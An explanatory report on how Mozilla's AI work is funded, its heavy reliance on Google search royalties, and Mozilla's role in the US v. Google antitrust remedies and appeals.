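# How Mozilla's AI Work Is Funded and Governed, and What Its Dependence on Google Means

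## How Mozilla is organised and where its money comes from

Mozilla is a group of organisations best known for the Firefox web browser. A US charity, the Mozilla Foundation, owns the whole group. Since 2019 the Foundation has campaigned, made grants and run projects for what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI that respects people's agency and whose makers answer for what it does. *Investing in a rebel alliance*, a chapter of Mozilla's latest annual report, calls it dangerous that a handful of big companies dominate AI. Google is one of those companies, and it provides most of Mozilla's revenue. The question is whether Mozilla can depend on Google's money without softening its criticism.

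### A charity that owns companies

Open-source developers led by former engineers of Netscape, an early browser company, created the Mozilla Foundation in California in 2003. The Foundation released Firefox in 2004 to compete with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and in 2005 it set up the Mozilla Corporation, which it wholly owns. According to the Wikipedia article *Mozilla Corporation*, the Corporation took over Firefox development and dealings with other businesses, while the Foundation limited itself to governance and policy.

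US tax law explains much of this arrangement. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2023, the Foundation owes no tax on income related to its charitable purpose but owes tax on income from unrelated business. A charity whose commercial business outgrew its charitable work could lose its exemption. The Corporation is an ordinary taxpaying company, so it can sign large commercial contracts without that risk. In 2023 the group set aside $14.4 million for income tax.

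Because the charitable Foundation owns the Corporation, there are no outside shareholders who could claim a dividend or press for a sale. The Corporation also pays the Foundation a yearly licence fee to use the Mozilla trademarks. *What we're building*, another chapter of Mozilla's annual report, presents non-profit control as the guarantee that the group's companies put the public interest first.

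For most of its history Mozilla consisted of the Foundation and the browser company. By the count of its finance and operating chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman, in *Financing an Open Internet*, it now has five parts, and each of them does something about AI:

- The Foundation pays for fellowships, grants, research and campaigns. It is also expanding the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing data sets.
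- The Corporation makes Firefox and is adding AI features to it, while promising to serve people who want no AI at all.
- MZLA Technologies makes the Thunderbird email program and plans to try out AI tools that users would have to switch on themselves.
- Mozilla Ventures, created in 2022 with $35 million of Mozilla's own money, buys stakes in startups. It has backed more than 50, several of them working on open AI models and tools.
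- Mozilla.ai, launched in March 2023 with a commitment of $30 million, writes free software that helps developers build on open-source AI.

Only the Corporation earns money on a large scale. Thunderbird relies largely on user donations, which came to $8.6 million in 2023. Mozilla.ai had no revenue when Muhlheim and Plohman wrote, and Ventures invests Mozilla's money in the hope of a later return. In an amicus brief (a written argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case), Mozilla (2025) cited Muhlheim's testimony that Firefox accounts for about 90% of revenue.

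### From a search to a royalty

Firefox is free to use, and Mozilla earns its money from the searches people make with it. Unless a user has chosen another search engine, Firefox sends queries typed into the address bar to the default one, with a code that marks them as coming from Firefox. If the user clicks on an advertisement in the results, the advertiser pays the search engine, which passes an agreed percentage of that revenue to Mozilla. Mozilla records this income as a royalty.

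Mozilla does not publish the percentage. If it were 25%, Mozilla would earn 50 cents from a click that cost the advertiser $2, and nothing from a search that led to no click.

The royalty is a share of sales, so it rises and falls with the number of Firefox users, how much they search and what advertisers will pay. Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, and the royalties for 2024 come to roughly $2.50 per user. The royalties vary by device and country. Desktop searches make up about 80% of Mozilla's US revenue, and only 27 million of the monthly users are in the United States.

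Google pays for the default search position in Firefox, which users can change in the settings. In a May 2025 post, Mozilla wrote that it chooses the default region by region, offers more than 50 search providers across its language versions, and signs no agreement that makes Google exclusive. The default position is still worth a great deal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the antitrust ruling that let Google go on paying browser makers but barred exclusive contracts, described default positions as the most efficient channels for distributing a search engine.

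### The switch to Yahoo and the return to Google

Google was the default search engine in Firefox from 2004 to 2014. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the Foundation and former chief executive, testified that Google was far ahead of its competitors at the time and was the most willing to accept Mozilla's refusal to deal exclusively. In 2006 the Corporation took in $66.8 million, 85% of it from Google. By 2014 royalties had reached $323.3 million, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*.

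In November 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine for its US users. Mozilla told the court that it still thought Google was better but wanted to encourage competition. Users complained almost immediately. Many switched to another search engine, so searches through the default fell, and some people eventually left Firefox. When the telecoms company Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla ended the agreement and went back to Google. Search traffic and revenue then rose again, and Mozilla has renewed the Google deal ever since.

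Mozilla gave this account to a judge it was asking to spare its payments from Google, and it did not say how many users it lost. Firefox has fallen a long way from its peak of 32% of the US desktop market, and the switch to Yahoo can hardly explain the whole decline. Even so, the basic facts rest on sworn testimony and on company documents that Mozilla cited as exhibits. They complicate the question of Mozilla's independence, because Mozilla did drop Google once, when another company was ready to pay, and now uses that experience as its main argument against doing so again.

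Microsoft's Bing would be the obvious substitute today. After the court found in 2024 that Google had broken competition law, Mozilla spent five months estimating what it would earn with Bing as the US default. It concluded that its desktop search revenue would fall, though the public copy of its brief omits the amount. Mozilla added that Microsoft would probably pay less once it no longer had to bid against Google, which seems hard to dispute even though Mozilla benefits from Google's payments.

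### What the accounts show

Mozilla published its latest consolidated accounts, which cover 2024, with its annual report on 27 January 2026. The accounts treat the Foundation and its subsidiaries as one body and exclude payments between them. Total revenue and support came to $680.4 million, including $498.2 million (73%) from royalties. According to a note to the accounts, 86% of revenue from customers came from one customer, which Mozilla does not name.

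Court evidence leaves little doubt that the customer is Google. Mozilla told the court that a ban on Google's payments would remove about 85% of its US revenue. The judge, Amit Mehta, had already written that Firefox "depends on Google's revenue share payments for its very survival". No other company could also account for more than four-fifths of Mozilla's customer revenue.

Mozilla's revenue from customers, which covers royalties, subscriptions and advertising, was about $565 million in 2024. Google paid about 86% of that, or $486 million, which is 71% of Mozilla's total revenue of $680.4 million. The total also includes donations and investment returns.

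Press reports and Mozilla's own statements give several other percentages, most of them compatible with this one. The 85% in the amicus brief covers only US revenue, and the 90% in Muhlheim's testimony covers everything Firefox earns, including advertisements unrelated to Google's search engine. Nerdschalk's *85% of Mozilla's Revenue at Risk!* reported the same testimony as 85% of $570 million. The site is not a strong source and may have applied a US percentage to a worldwide total, but the result, about $485 million, is almost the same as the estimate from the accounts.

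The $658.5 million that Mozilla's annual report gives as "Firefox related income" for 2024 does not fit the other figures. It would be 97% of all revenue and is about $90 million more than everything customers paid. It may include investment returns, but Mozilla offers no breakdown.

The accounts for earlier years show how Mozilla's dependence on Google has changed. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the last two rows are estimates made the same way as the 2024 figure.

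| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | 510.4 | 494.9 | 498.2 |
| Subscriptions and advertising | 75.7 | 64.8 | about 67 |
| Total revenue and support | 593.5 | 653.0 | 680.4 |
| Largest customer's share of customer revenue | 81% | 85% | 86% |
| Estimated payments from that customer | 475 | 476 | 486 |
| Those payments as a share of total revenue | 80% | 73% | 71% |

By this calculation, Google's payments hardly changed in 2023 and rose by about $10 million in 2024. Their share of total revenue still fell because of changes in Mozilla's investment returns. In 2022 its investments lost about $10 million, even after counting interest and dividends. In 2023 they gained $71 million, more than subscriptions and advertising combined. Mozilla built up those investments while search was its main source of income, so they are a poor measure of its progress in finding other customers.

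Mozilla has come to rely more on Google relative to its other customers. If everything Google pays is a royalty, the other search engines together paid Mozilla about $35 million in 2022, $19 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Each figure could be off by about $3 million because the published percentages are rounded, but the payments clearly fell. This fits the explanation Muhlheim and Plohman gave for the weak royalties of 2023, that some search partners did not renew their distribution deals.

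Total royalties have gradually fallen from the $527.6 million that Mozilla Foundation recorded for 2021. A small rise in 2024 recovered about a tenth of the decline.

### Attempts to earn money elsewhere

Mozilla has said for years that it wants other sources of income, and its annual report lists more varied revenue among the measures it uses to judge itself. It mainly hoped to earn this income from subscriptions and advertising. In 2023 subscription revenue came mostly from a VPN, which hides a user's location and encrypts the connection, and from Pocket, an app for saving articles to read later. Advertising revenue came from sponsored links on Firefox's new tab page and from ads in Pocket's newsletters and on other websites.

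These businesses shrank by 14% in 2023. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) drew attention to the fall because subscriptions and advertising were supposed to make up for declining royalties. Muhlheim and Plohman blamed the drop in display advertising on Mozilla's heavy reliance on a few industries that did badly in the second half of the year.

Early in 2024 the Corporation closed two newer ventures, a social network and a virtual-reality service. It put its effort into AI products and Anonym, a business that sells advertising designed to protect privacy. Income from subscriptions and advertising recovered slightly that year, to about $67 million, but would have to grow more than eightfold to replace Google's payments.

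Mozilla doubts that advertising could replace Google's payments. It argued in its brief that building an advertising business takes money it would not have if Google stopped paying, and that its commitment to privacy rules out the more lucrative kinds of advertising. The results so far give no reason to think Mozilla understated the alternatives, although it had a strong incentive to do so because it was defending its largest contract.

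In 2026 the Corporation turned to partnerships. On 18 August it added Startpage, a private search engine from the Netherlands, to the built-in choices for desktop users in Germany, France, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Firefox users were already running more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons and manual settings, according to *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026). That is about five searches a year for each of Firefox's monthly users. Users must select Startpage themselves, so Google remains the default wherever it already was.

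Two other agreements took effect on the same day. Exa, a company that retrieves web pages for AI systems, now supplies material for AI answers in Firefox, and NVIDIA made its cloud gaming service available in the browser. Rijo thinks the three deals show that Mozilla has decided to buy what it cannot build. If so, some of them may cost Mozilla money.

On 16 September Mozilla announced that it would add a model from the French AI company Mistral to the choices in Smart Window, an AI assistant for Firefox that is still in testing. The announcement gives no payment terms, and at least for now it matters more for the variety of AI in the browser than for Mozilla's finances. The step most likely to bring in a new kind of paying customer came on 12 October with Firefox Enterprise, a version of the browser for organisations. Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* presents it to institutions that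 want to rely less on a few large suppliers.

None of this can appear in Mozilla's accounts for some time. Mozilla did not publish its 2024 figures until January 2026, and on the same timetable its 2026 figures would come out around the beginning of 2028. Its public statements do not suggest that the new partners have changed much. MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026), published eight days before the Startpage launch, reports that Mozilla was still warning that it might have to leave the browser market if Google's payments stopped.

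## Three views of Mozilla's Google money

Mozilla's warning that it might leave the browser market is part of a longer argument about what Google gets for its money. Mozilla says Google gets a default position that most Firefox users want it to have. Some Firefox users and free-software writers suspect that the money also makes Mozilla more cautious about criticizing Google. Competition campaigners object that the payments protect Google's monopoly in search, whatever good Mozilla does with the money.

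Mozilla has had to defend the payments in *United States v. Google*, although it is not a party to the case. The US government and a group of states sued in 2020 over the agreements that make Google the default search engine in Apple's Safari, in Firefox and on Android phones. The government wants the court to ban Google from paying browser and device makers to distribute its search engine.

### Mozilla's case for the payments

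Mozilla's main argument, which it made to the trial court in its 2025 brief, is that a payment ban would leave it struggling to maintain Gecko, its browser engine. An engine is the program that turns a website's code into the page on the screen. Only three major engines remain, and Google and Apple own the other two. Gecko also powers some other independent browsers. Websites have to work with the engines people use, so an engine's owner has a say in the web's technical standards. Mozilla told the court that Google and Apple would gain more control over those standards if it gave up Gecko. Mozilla also said of Gecko, "If it disappears, so does the open web," in a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Google has lost its ad tech monopoly trial... and Mozilla is scared*.

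Mozilla also says that its work benefits people who never use Firefox. When Apple added tracking protection to its browser, it thanked Mozilla for the policy that inspired the feature. Common Voice, Mozilla's free speech-recognition project, covers 180 languages, many of which the technology industry has largely ignored. A document that Mozilla quoted to the court lists funding "advocacy efforts that seek to promote a healthier internet ecosystem" as one reason to renew the Google contract, which would mean that Google helps pay for campaigns against companies like itself.

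Mozilla insists that it picks Google on merit. It cites the failed switch to Yahoo, its research on how Firefox users search with Bing, and testimony from Tasneem Chipty, the government's own economic expert, that Google has been the best search engine for the last 20 years. But the document that mentions advocacy also says Google offers the best rates. Since 2017, then, both quality and money have favored Google, so Mozilla has not had to choose between them.

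### The suspicion of capture

On the day of the 2024 ruling against Google, Fortune (2024) anticipated a fairly mild complaint, that Mozilla had not done enough with the money to set Firefox apart. The more serious charge is that Mozilla has lost its independence by relying on the money. This could happen without any orders from Google, because managers who depend on one contract for most of their revenue have a reason to believe the contract is good for the public and to avoid quarrels that might endanger it.

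Critics can find some support for this in the court record. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified against the proposed remedies during Google's defence. When Google appealed, one of its vice presidents, Lee-Anne Mulholland (2026), complained in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that the court had "discounted compelling testimony" from Apple and Mozilla. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google then told the appeals court that both companies "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue.

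Besides asking the courts to spare its income, Mozilla filed a brief in May 2026 against the finding that its contract with Google was exclusive in practice, as MLex's *Mozilla tells US court agreement with Google not 'de facto exclusive agreement'* (2026) reports. Whether the browser contracts were exclusive is one of the main points in Google's appeal. ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics research centre that supports Google in the appeal, also disputes the finding, arguing that a single default was a design choice by Apple and Mozilla.

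Mozilla's position on choice screens also suits its finances. It supports screens where users of a new phone or computer pick a browser, but opposes requiring independent browsers to show similar screens for search engines. Mozilla says that Apple, Google and Microsoft use their operating systems to favour their own browsers, whereas it does not own the search engine it selects. The distinction is reasonable, but exempting independent browsers would also protect the default search position that Mozilla sells.

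Almost any company would defend its largest contract in court, so these filings are weak evidence that Google has influenced Mozilla's views on other subjects, such as AI. They do show that Mozilla has a financial interest in what it says about the search market.

### The case against paying for defaults

Campaigners against the payments argue that a default position brings a search engine more queries, which give it data for better results and more opportunities to sell advertisements. It can then use the extra revenue to outbid its rivals for the next default position. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes trial judge Amit Mehta's finding that queries from default placements gave Google an "insurmountable quality and monetization advantage".

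If this is right, Mozilla's evidence about user preferences proves less than it seems to. Firefox users may well have disliked Yahoo because Google was better, but Google was better partly because buying so many defaults had given it more queries to learn from. A test that compares the search engines as they are now will therefore favour Google.

The campaigners do not need to show that Mozilla wastes the money. The US Department of Justice points out that payments to prevent competition often benefit their recipients, but denies that this makes them good for competition. It compares the loss of this income to the hardship of shareholders in an earlier antitrust case. The Supreme Court did not accept that hardship as a reason for an ineffective remedy.

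Several groups filed amicus briefs on this side in August 2026. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) wants the appeals court to prohibit what it calls Google's "payment-for-default mechanism", which it says Mehta condemned in his first ruling and left in place in his second. Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, wants the court to cancel the part of the order that allows payments for search, according to MLex's *Google's search defaults cut off path rivals needed to grow* (2026). *Brief of Amicus Curiae Duck Duck Go, Inc* (2026) also supports the government. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a ban could open default positions to Google's competitors.

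In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state officials say that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

### Why the judge allowed the payments

In August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. He held hearings on remedies in 2025. The government proposed barring Google for ten years from paying companies to distribute its search engine or its generative AI products, and requiring it to sell its Chrome browser.

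Muhlheim called the proposed restrictions an "existential threat" to Mozilla. He testified that they would probably force severe budget cuts and put Firefox's long-term future at risk, PYMNTS reported. If Mozilla spent less on Firefox, it would also risk losing users and the searches that any replacement partner would pay for. The danger to Mozilla is therefore larger than the first year's loss of revenue would suggest.

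In September 2025 Mehta rejected both the sale of Chrome and the payment ban. For six years Google may not make exclusive agreements to distribute Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, its AI chatbot. It must also share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. It may still pay Apple, Mozilla and others for distribution. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reports that Mehta feared distributors might respond to a ban by keeping Google as the default for no payment, or by taking money from a search engine he considered worse.

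Mehta acknowledged that he had to consider harm to other companies even if it meant "forgoing a remedy that could help restore competition". He also relied on a study suggesting that a ban would greatly reduce Google's market share but leave consumers worse off, because most of them currently prefer Google. The study did not measure what consumers would gain in the long run from better competitors, the main benefit the government expects.

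Mehta allowed all of Google's payments to its partners partly because of the danger to partners such as Mozilla, even though Mozilla receives less than 2% of the money. *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (Belfiore, 2026) puts the total at more than $26 billion a year.

### The Bing study and the case for an exemption

Mozilla's most specific evidence about a payment ban is its study of Bing, which projected a loss in Mozilla's US desktop search revenue over three years. Mozilla considers this an underestimate because the projection left out mobile devices, other countries and the likelihood that Microsoft would pay less without Google bidding against it.

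The amount is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mozilla expected to lose a tenth of this revenue or most of it. Mozilla cited its Bing research again in its August 2026 brief, but TechCentral.ie reports only that revenue would fall "sharply". A sharp fall could still leave enough money for a smaller Firefox, so the research supports Mozilla's claim of serious harm better than its claim that it might have to close the browser.

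According to Mozilla, the government never challenged the study's method or results. Government lawyers instead suggested that Mozilla could sign with another search engine or sell more advertising. On appeal, the US Department of Justice argues for a ban without discussing the study. It says a ban would immediately make distributors look for payments from other search engines, and that financial harm to distributors would not justify an ineffective remedy. This argument may be legally sound, but it does not address Mozilla's prediction.

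Mozilla's better argument is that the court could exempt it from a ban with little harm to competition. Google's agreements with independent browser developers (those that do not also make devices or operating systems) account for 2.3% of its US search traffic. Chipty estimated that applying the ban to them would move only 0.6% of Google's market share to other search engines. Mozilla therefore asked Mehta in 2025 to exempt independent browsers, and said that other jurisdictions had taken a similar approach with support from Google's search rivals.

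If the two percentages have roughly the same base, only about a quarter of the searches in these browsers would move to a competitor. Most users would switch back to Google, which would get their searches for free. Mozilla would lose its royalties on those searches, and competition would increase very little. The estimate comes from the government's own expert, so it is harder to dismiss than the Bing study.

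### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 to overturn the whole verdict. The government and the states, which had won the case, cross-appealed because they want more than the court granted. They are no longer asking for the sale of Chrome, but they want the appeals court to set aside Mehta's refusal to ban payments and make him decide the question again. A government victory on appeal would therefore not immediately stop Google's payments to Mozilla.

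The cross-appeal relies mainly on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont, which had unlawfully acquired shares in another company. The trial judge had declined to order a sale of the shares because it would hurt innocent shareholders, and the Supreme Court reversed him. The US Department of Justice reads the decision to mean that a court must first identify the remedies that would restore competition, and may consider hardship to outsiders only if there are two or more. The department says Mehta weighed the hardship without deciding whether his order would restore competition without a ban.

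Even on the government's reading, Mozilla can argue for an exemption. In a footnote, the Department accepts that if a partial and a complete ban would both be effective, the judge could consider which does less harm to third parties. A ban that exempted independent browsers would be partial, and Chipty's estimate is good evidence that it would be nearly as effective as a complete ban.

Others have looked for a compromise on the size of the payments. *Pay for Half*, a proposal co-written by Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, would cap Google's payments so that at least half of the market was open to rivals, while distributors kept some of their revenue. Depending on how a court applied the cap, Mozilla might lose half its royalties, or none if Apple and Samsung had to open enough of the market. Cooper is also one of eight economists, lawyers and technologists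 who, according to the institute, support the cross-appeal in a brief and ask for a stronger remedy.

Mozilla's August 2026 brief, which contains its warning about leaving the browser market, opposes any such change. MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) summarizes Mozilla's argument that Mehta's order has already "positioned rivals to compete with Google on the merits". Mozilla says it takes no side in the wider case, but that is hard to reconcile with its May brief, which argued against a finding that the government needs.

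The appeals court has not ruled. The government's final brief, dated 21 October 2026, still listed oral argument as unscheduled. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear them as soon as 9 December. Even on that timetable, a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

### Does Google now buy distribution for its AI?

The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, argues in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) that Google is now spreading Gemini the way it spread its search engine. It cites a joint announcement by Google and Apple in January 2026 that made Gemini a basis for Apple's own AI models. Apple is Google's customer in that arrangement, whereas Google pays Apple in the search agreements. The deal may well strengthen Google in AI, but it is an awkward example because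 Google is not paying for placement, as it does in Firefox.

The argument is more convincing where search and AI overlap. Mehta found that Google was increasingly building generative AI into its search engine, so when Google pays to be the default search engine, it also pays to put its AI in front of people. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* gives this as a reason competition in search matters more than before. This reasoning applies to Firefox as much as to Safari. Someone who types a question into the Firefox address bar may get an answer written by Google's AI, on a page whose advertisements earn Mozilla a royalty.

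Mehta tried to address the problem by barring exclusive deals for the Gemini app and letting some AI companies obtain Google's search data. Google itself had proposed extending the limits on its contracts to generative AI. But Google can still use its search profits to outbid other AI companies, and Mehta offered only the "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution". The government warns that AI products have a short time to challenge Google in search, and that a ban imposed years from now could come too late.

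Google replies that it faces intense competition, including from well-funded start-ups. This argument is stronger for AI than for search, because several AI companies could afford to bid for a place in a browser or on a phone. The campaigners have so far shown that paid search defaults bring Google's AI to more people, but not that the payments have shut out its AI rivals.

### Is Mozilla's position consistent?

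Mozilla campaigns against the concentration of AI in a few companies while defending payments that help one of them. In the 2025 brief, Mozilla responded that it supports more competition in search, but not at the expense of competition among browsers and browser engines. Weakening Google in search would not be worth it if Google and Apple ended up with all the browser engines. Mozilla also quoted Mehta's worry that a ban on the payments might just replace Google with another giant, Microsoft.

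That position is consistent as long as Mozilla is asking for special treatment for small, independent browsers. Someone can oppose a monopoly and still object to a remedy that would bankrupt one of the monopolist's few competitors in another market. But the proposed ban applied to generative AI products as well as search, so the exemption Mozilla wanted would also have let Google pay to put Gemini in Firefox.

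Mozilla's 2026 filings are harder to reconcile with its campaigns. Mozilla is asking the appeals court to uphold Mehta's refusal of a ban, which means defending Google's much larger payments to Apple as well as the payments Mozilla receives. The form of the appeal partly explains this, since the court will either uphold the refusal or send the issue back. But Mozilla could have accepted a ban on payments to Apple and Samsung and asked only for an exemption for itself, which would have fitted its views on concentrated power much better.

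Mozilla and its critics still disagree on two questions of fact. The first is whether Mozilla's AI work would largely end without search royalties. If so, Mozilla can fairly say that a payment ban would silence a critic of the big AI companies, but this defence is much weaker if other money could sustain the work. The second is whether Mozilla has been softer on Google than on companies that do not pay it, and the charge of capture depends on the answer.

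## How far the AI work depends on search money

Mozilla funds its AI work from two separate budgets. The Foundation spends about $40 million a year, and Mozilla's companies spend much more on AI products and startups. The Libre News complains that commentators usually treat the Foundation and its subsidiaries as a single entity. This obscures how much each depends on search money, because the Foundation's spending is small enough to continue after a loss of search revenue that would severely damage the companies.

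### Two AI budgets

The Mozilla Foundation spent $41.2 million in total in 2024, not counting its subsidiaries, according to the yearly tax returns (Form 990s) compiled in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*. The whole group planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, with roughly 20% of it, or $130 million, going to AI, including the Foundation's grants and fellowships. Even if the Foundation spent as much in 2026 as in 2024, and all of it on AI, it would account for less than a third of the $130 million.

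How much of the Foundation's own spending goes to AI depends on what counts as AI work. Muhlheim and Plohman report that it spent $26 million on its programmes in 2023: $17.2 million on grants and fellowships, $6.2 million on campaigns and its festival, MozFest, and $2.6 million on research. They tie all of this to trustworthy AI, which is a broad reading, since that year's campaigns also dealt with privacy and website blocking in France. The same three programmes cost $22 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Mozilla Foundation*.

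The Foundation spent almost $11 million on advocacy of trustworthy AI in 2024, according to BohwaZ, an online commentator who read its tax return. This is about a quarter of the Foundation's spending and probably leaves out some AI fellowships and grants. Even so, it is well above the $6.5 million the Foundation received in contributions that year.

The $30 million for Mozilla.ai and the $35 million for Mozilla Ventures were one-off commitments. The Foundation supplied the entire Ventures fund, as Sawers (2022) reported in *Mozilla launches $35M venture capital fund for early-stage ‘responsible’ startups*. Mark Surman, then the Foundation's executive director, told Sawers that the money came from "Mozilla's long-term savings" and that public donations went only to advocacy and philanthropy. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) later told its board that it had put some of its reserves into both Ventures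 and Mozilla.ai.

Mozilla Ventures had invested only $12.7 million of its $35 million when Muhlheim and Plohman wrote, so an end to Google's payments would not have immediately stopped it from backing startups.

### The licence fee

The Foundation's income in 2024 was $37.2 million. Of this, $22.6 million came from the licence fee for the Mozilla trademarks, $6.8 million from investments, $6.5 million from contributions, and about $1.3 million from smaller sources.

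The fee is easy to overlook in the Form 990 because the Foundation reports it as income from its charitable programmes and enters zero on the line for royalties. In its 2023 filing, which Intellispect reproduces in part, the Foundation describes the fee as the return on the assets and trademarks it had invested in software that keeps the web and email open to the public.

Google's share of the fee can only be estimated. If Google is Mozilla's one large customer and all its payments are royalties, it provided about $486 million of the $498.2 million in royalties for 2024, or 97.5%. If the fee is also proportional to royalties, about $22 million of it came from Google, which is 59% of the Foundation's income.

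Past payments support the assumption that the fee follows royalties. The fee was about 3.8% of royalties in each year from 2021 to 2023. The Mozilla Foundation (2022) also told its board that trademark income rose 22% in 2021 because of strong search revenue.

In 2024, however, the fee rose to 4.5% of royalties, which had hardly changed. Either the Foundation began charging a higher rate or more of the money came from something other than search. BohwaZ notes that the company behind Thunderbird also pays for its trademark, but Thunderbird raised only $8.6 million in 2023, so a higher rate seems more likely. If the whole increase came from sources unrelated to search, Google's part would be about $18.4 million, just under half of the Foundation's income.

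### Contributions have fallen since the turn to AI

Between 2019, when the Foundation turned to trustworthy AI, and 2024, contributions to the Foundation fell by 44% while its spending nearly doubled. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and come from ProPublica. Most programme income comes from the licence fee.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
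| Contributions | 11.7 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Programme income | 15.9 | 16.5 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| Investment income | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.9 | 37.6 | 6.8 |
| Total income | 28.4 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 37.2 |
| Contributions as a share of income | 41.3% | 36.1% | 32.4% | 18.2% | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| Total spending | 21.9 | 18.2 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 41.2 |

Excluding investment income, contributions fell from 42% of the Foundation's income in 2019 to 21% in 2024. Including it makes the fall look larger. From 2020 to 2024 the Foundation received $42.9 million in contributions and spent $152.8 million, so donors could have covered at most 28% of its spending.

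The Foundation's investment income for 2022 and 2023 is too high to have come from the markets alone. It began 2022 with $77 million in assets and reported $20.9 million of investment income that year, while the group's investments as a whole lost about $10 million. In 2023 it reported $37.6 million, equal to 39% of its assets at the start of the year.

The most likely explanation is that the Corporation paid the Foundation dividends, which consolidated accounts cancel out. The agenda for the Foundation's April 2022 board meeting includes an item called "MoFo Dividend" (MoFo is Mozilla's short name for the Foundation). If the Corporation did pay dividends, they were a second way for search money to reach the Foundation, and they were larger than the licence fee in both years. The timing suggests that the dividends helped pay for Ventures and Mozilla.ai.

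### What other funders pay for

Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile drawn from US tax filings, lists $16.7 million in grants to the Foundation from 61 funders between 2018 and 2025. Four of them gave 86% of the total: the Ford Foundation ($6.8 million), the Gates Foundation ($3.3 million), the Mellon Foundation ($2.4 million) and Omidyar Network ($1.9 million). Google is not among the 25 largest funders.

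Ford mainly pays for fellowships. In 2024 it gave $1.4 million to place technologists with organisations in the Global South, and $583,000 towards the general costs of Mozilla's fellowship programme. Mellon gave $900,000 in 2023 to bring the humanities into the Responsible Computing Challenge, which helps universities teach the ethics of computing. That year the Challenge gave $2.7 million to 33 universities in Kenya, India and the United States.

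The Gates Foundation's filings list its grants to Mozilla under agriculture and financial services for the poor. The money probably went to Common Voice. Developers have used its Swahili recordings in a chatbot that advises farmers. Governments contributed less, about $600,000 in 2023.

Much of this support comes as restricted grants, which the Foundation may spend only on the purpose the donor names. A donor can choose the subject and the region, and can decline to renew the grant. The Foundation could not, for example, spend Ford's $1.4 million on a campaign about Google's search monopoly. But the restriction does not in itself give the donor a say over what a fellow concludes.

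The licence fee has no such limits. For its 2024 programmes, the Foundation budgeted for $24.3 million of unrestricted income, of which $18.5 million was the fee. So about three-quarters of the money it could use as it liked, including to criticise Google, was expected to come from its own subsidiaries, and most of that ultimately from Google. Funding from other foundations has made the fellowships and university courses less dependent on search money, but it has reduced the campaigns' dependence much less. The campaign team spends nearly 90% of its budget on its own staff, which project grants often do not cover.

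Small donors are a better source of money for campaigns. They gave $3.45 million in 2023, about 50% more than in 2022. But the Foundation finds some of them through Firefox. When it campaigned against website blocking in France, ads on Firefox's new tab page brought in 20,000 people who took action, a quarter of whom became donors. If Firefox lost its users, the Foundation would lose one of its ways of reaching new donors as well as its licence fee.

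At the start of 2024, the Foundation cut its fundraising forecast for 2023 to 2025 from $44.1 million to $30.4 million, mostly because it expected less from institutions. It told the board that hiring staff and setting up new systems had taken longer than planned. It still thought fundraising could match the licence fee in 2026, at $18.5 million each. Contributions in 2024 were $6.5 million, against a budget of $10.3 million, so they would have to nearly triple in two years to reach that.

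Some of the Foundation's partnerships may cost it money rather than bring in new funding. In October 2025 it joined Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Omidyar, that together promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that serves people. Mozilla is one of the funders, so none of that money counts as income for it. Mozilla's September 2026 project with Canada and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, is too recent to appear in any published accounts.

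### Why grants fell in 2024

The Foundation's grants and fellowships fell from $6.4 million in 2023 to $2.2 million in 2024, partly because fundraising was weak. Mozilla Foundation's *MoFo Programs Year in Review* (2023) reported to the board that managers had introduced "cost controls in response to slower than expected fundraising".

Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Foundation's total spending rose in 2024. Salaries for non-executive staff went up 12%, to $11.3 million. The November staff cuts came too late in the year to save much.

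The timing of awards probably matters more. Grantable also tracks the Foundation's grants to US organisations, which have alternated between high and low years: $3.1 million in 2019, $0.9 million in 2020, $2.6 million in 2021, $1 million in 2022, $3.8 million in 2023 and $0.7 million in 2024. The Responsible Computing Challenge shows how this can happen. Adelphi and Bucknell universities each received $150,000 in 2023 for courses on responsible computing, whereas the Challenge's 2024 grants included several renewals of $49,000. Grants to US organisations in 2024 were 81% lower than in 2023, but 28% lower than in 2022, the previous low year.

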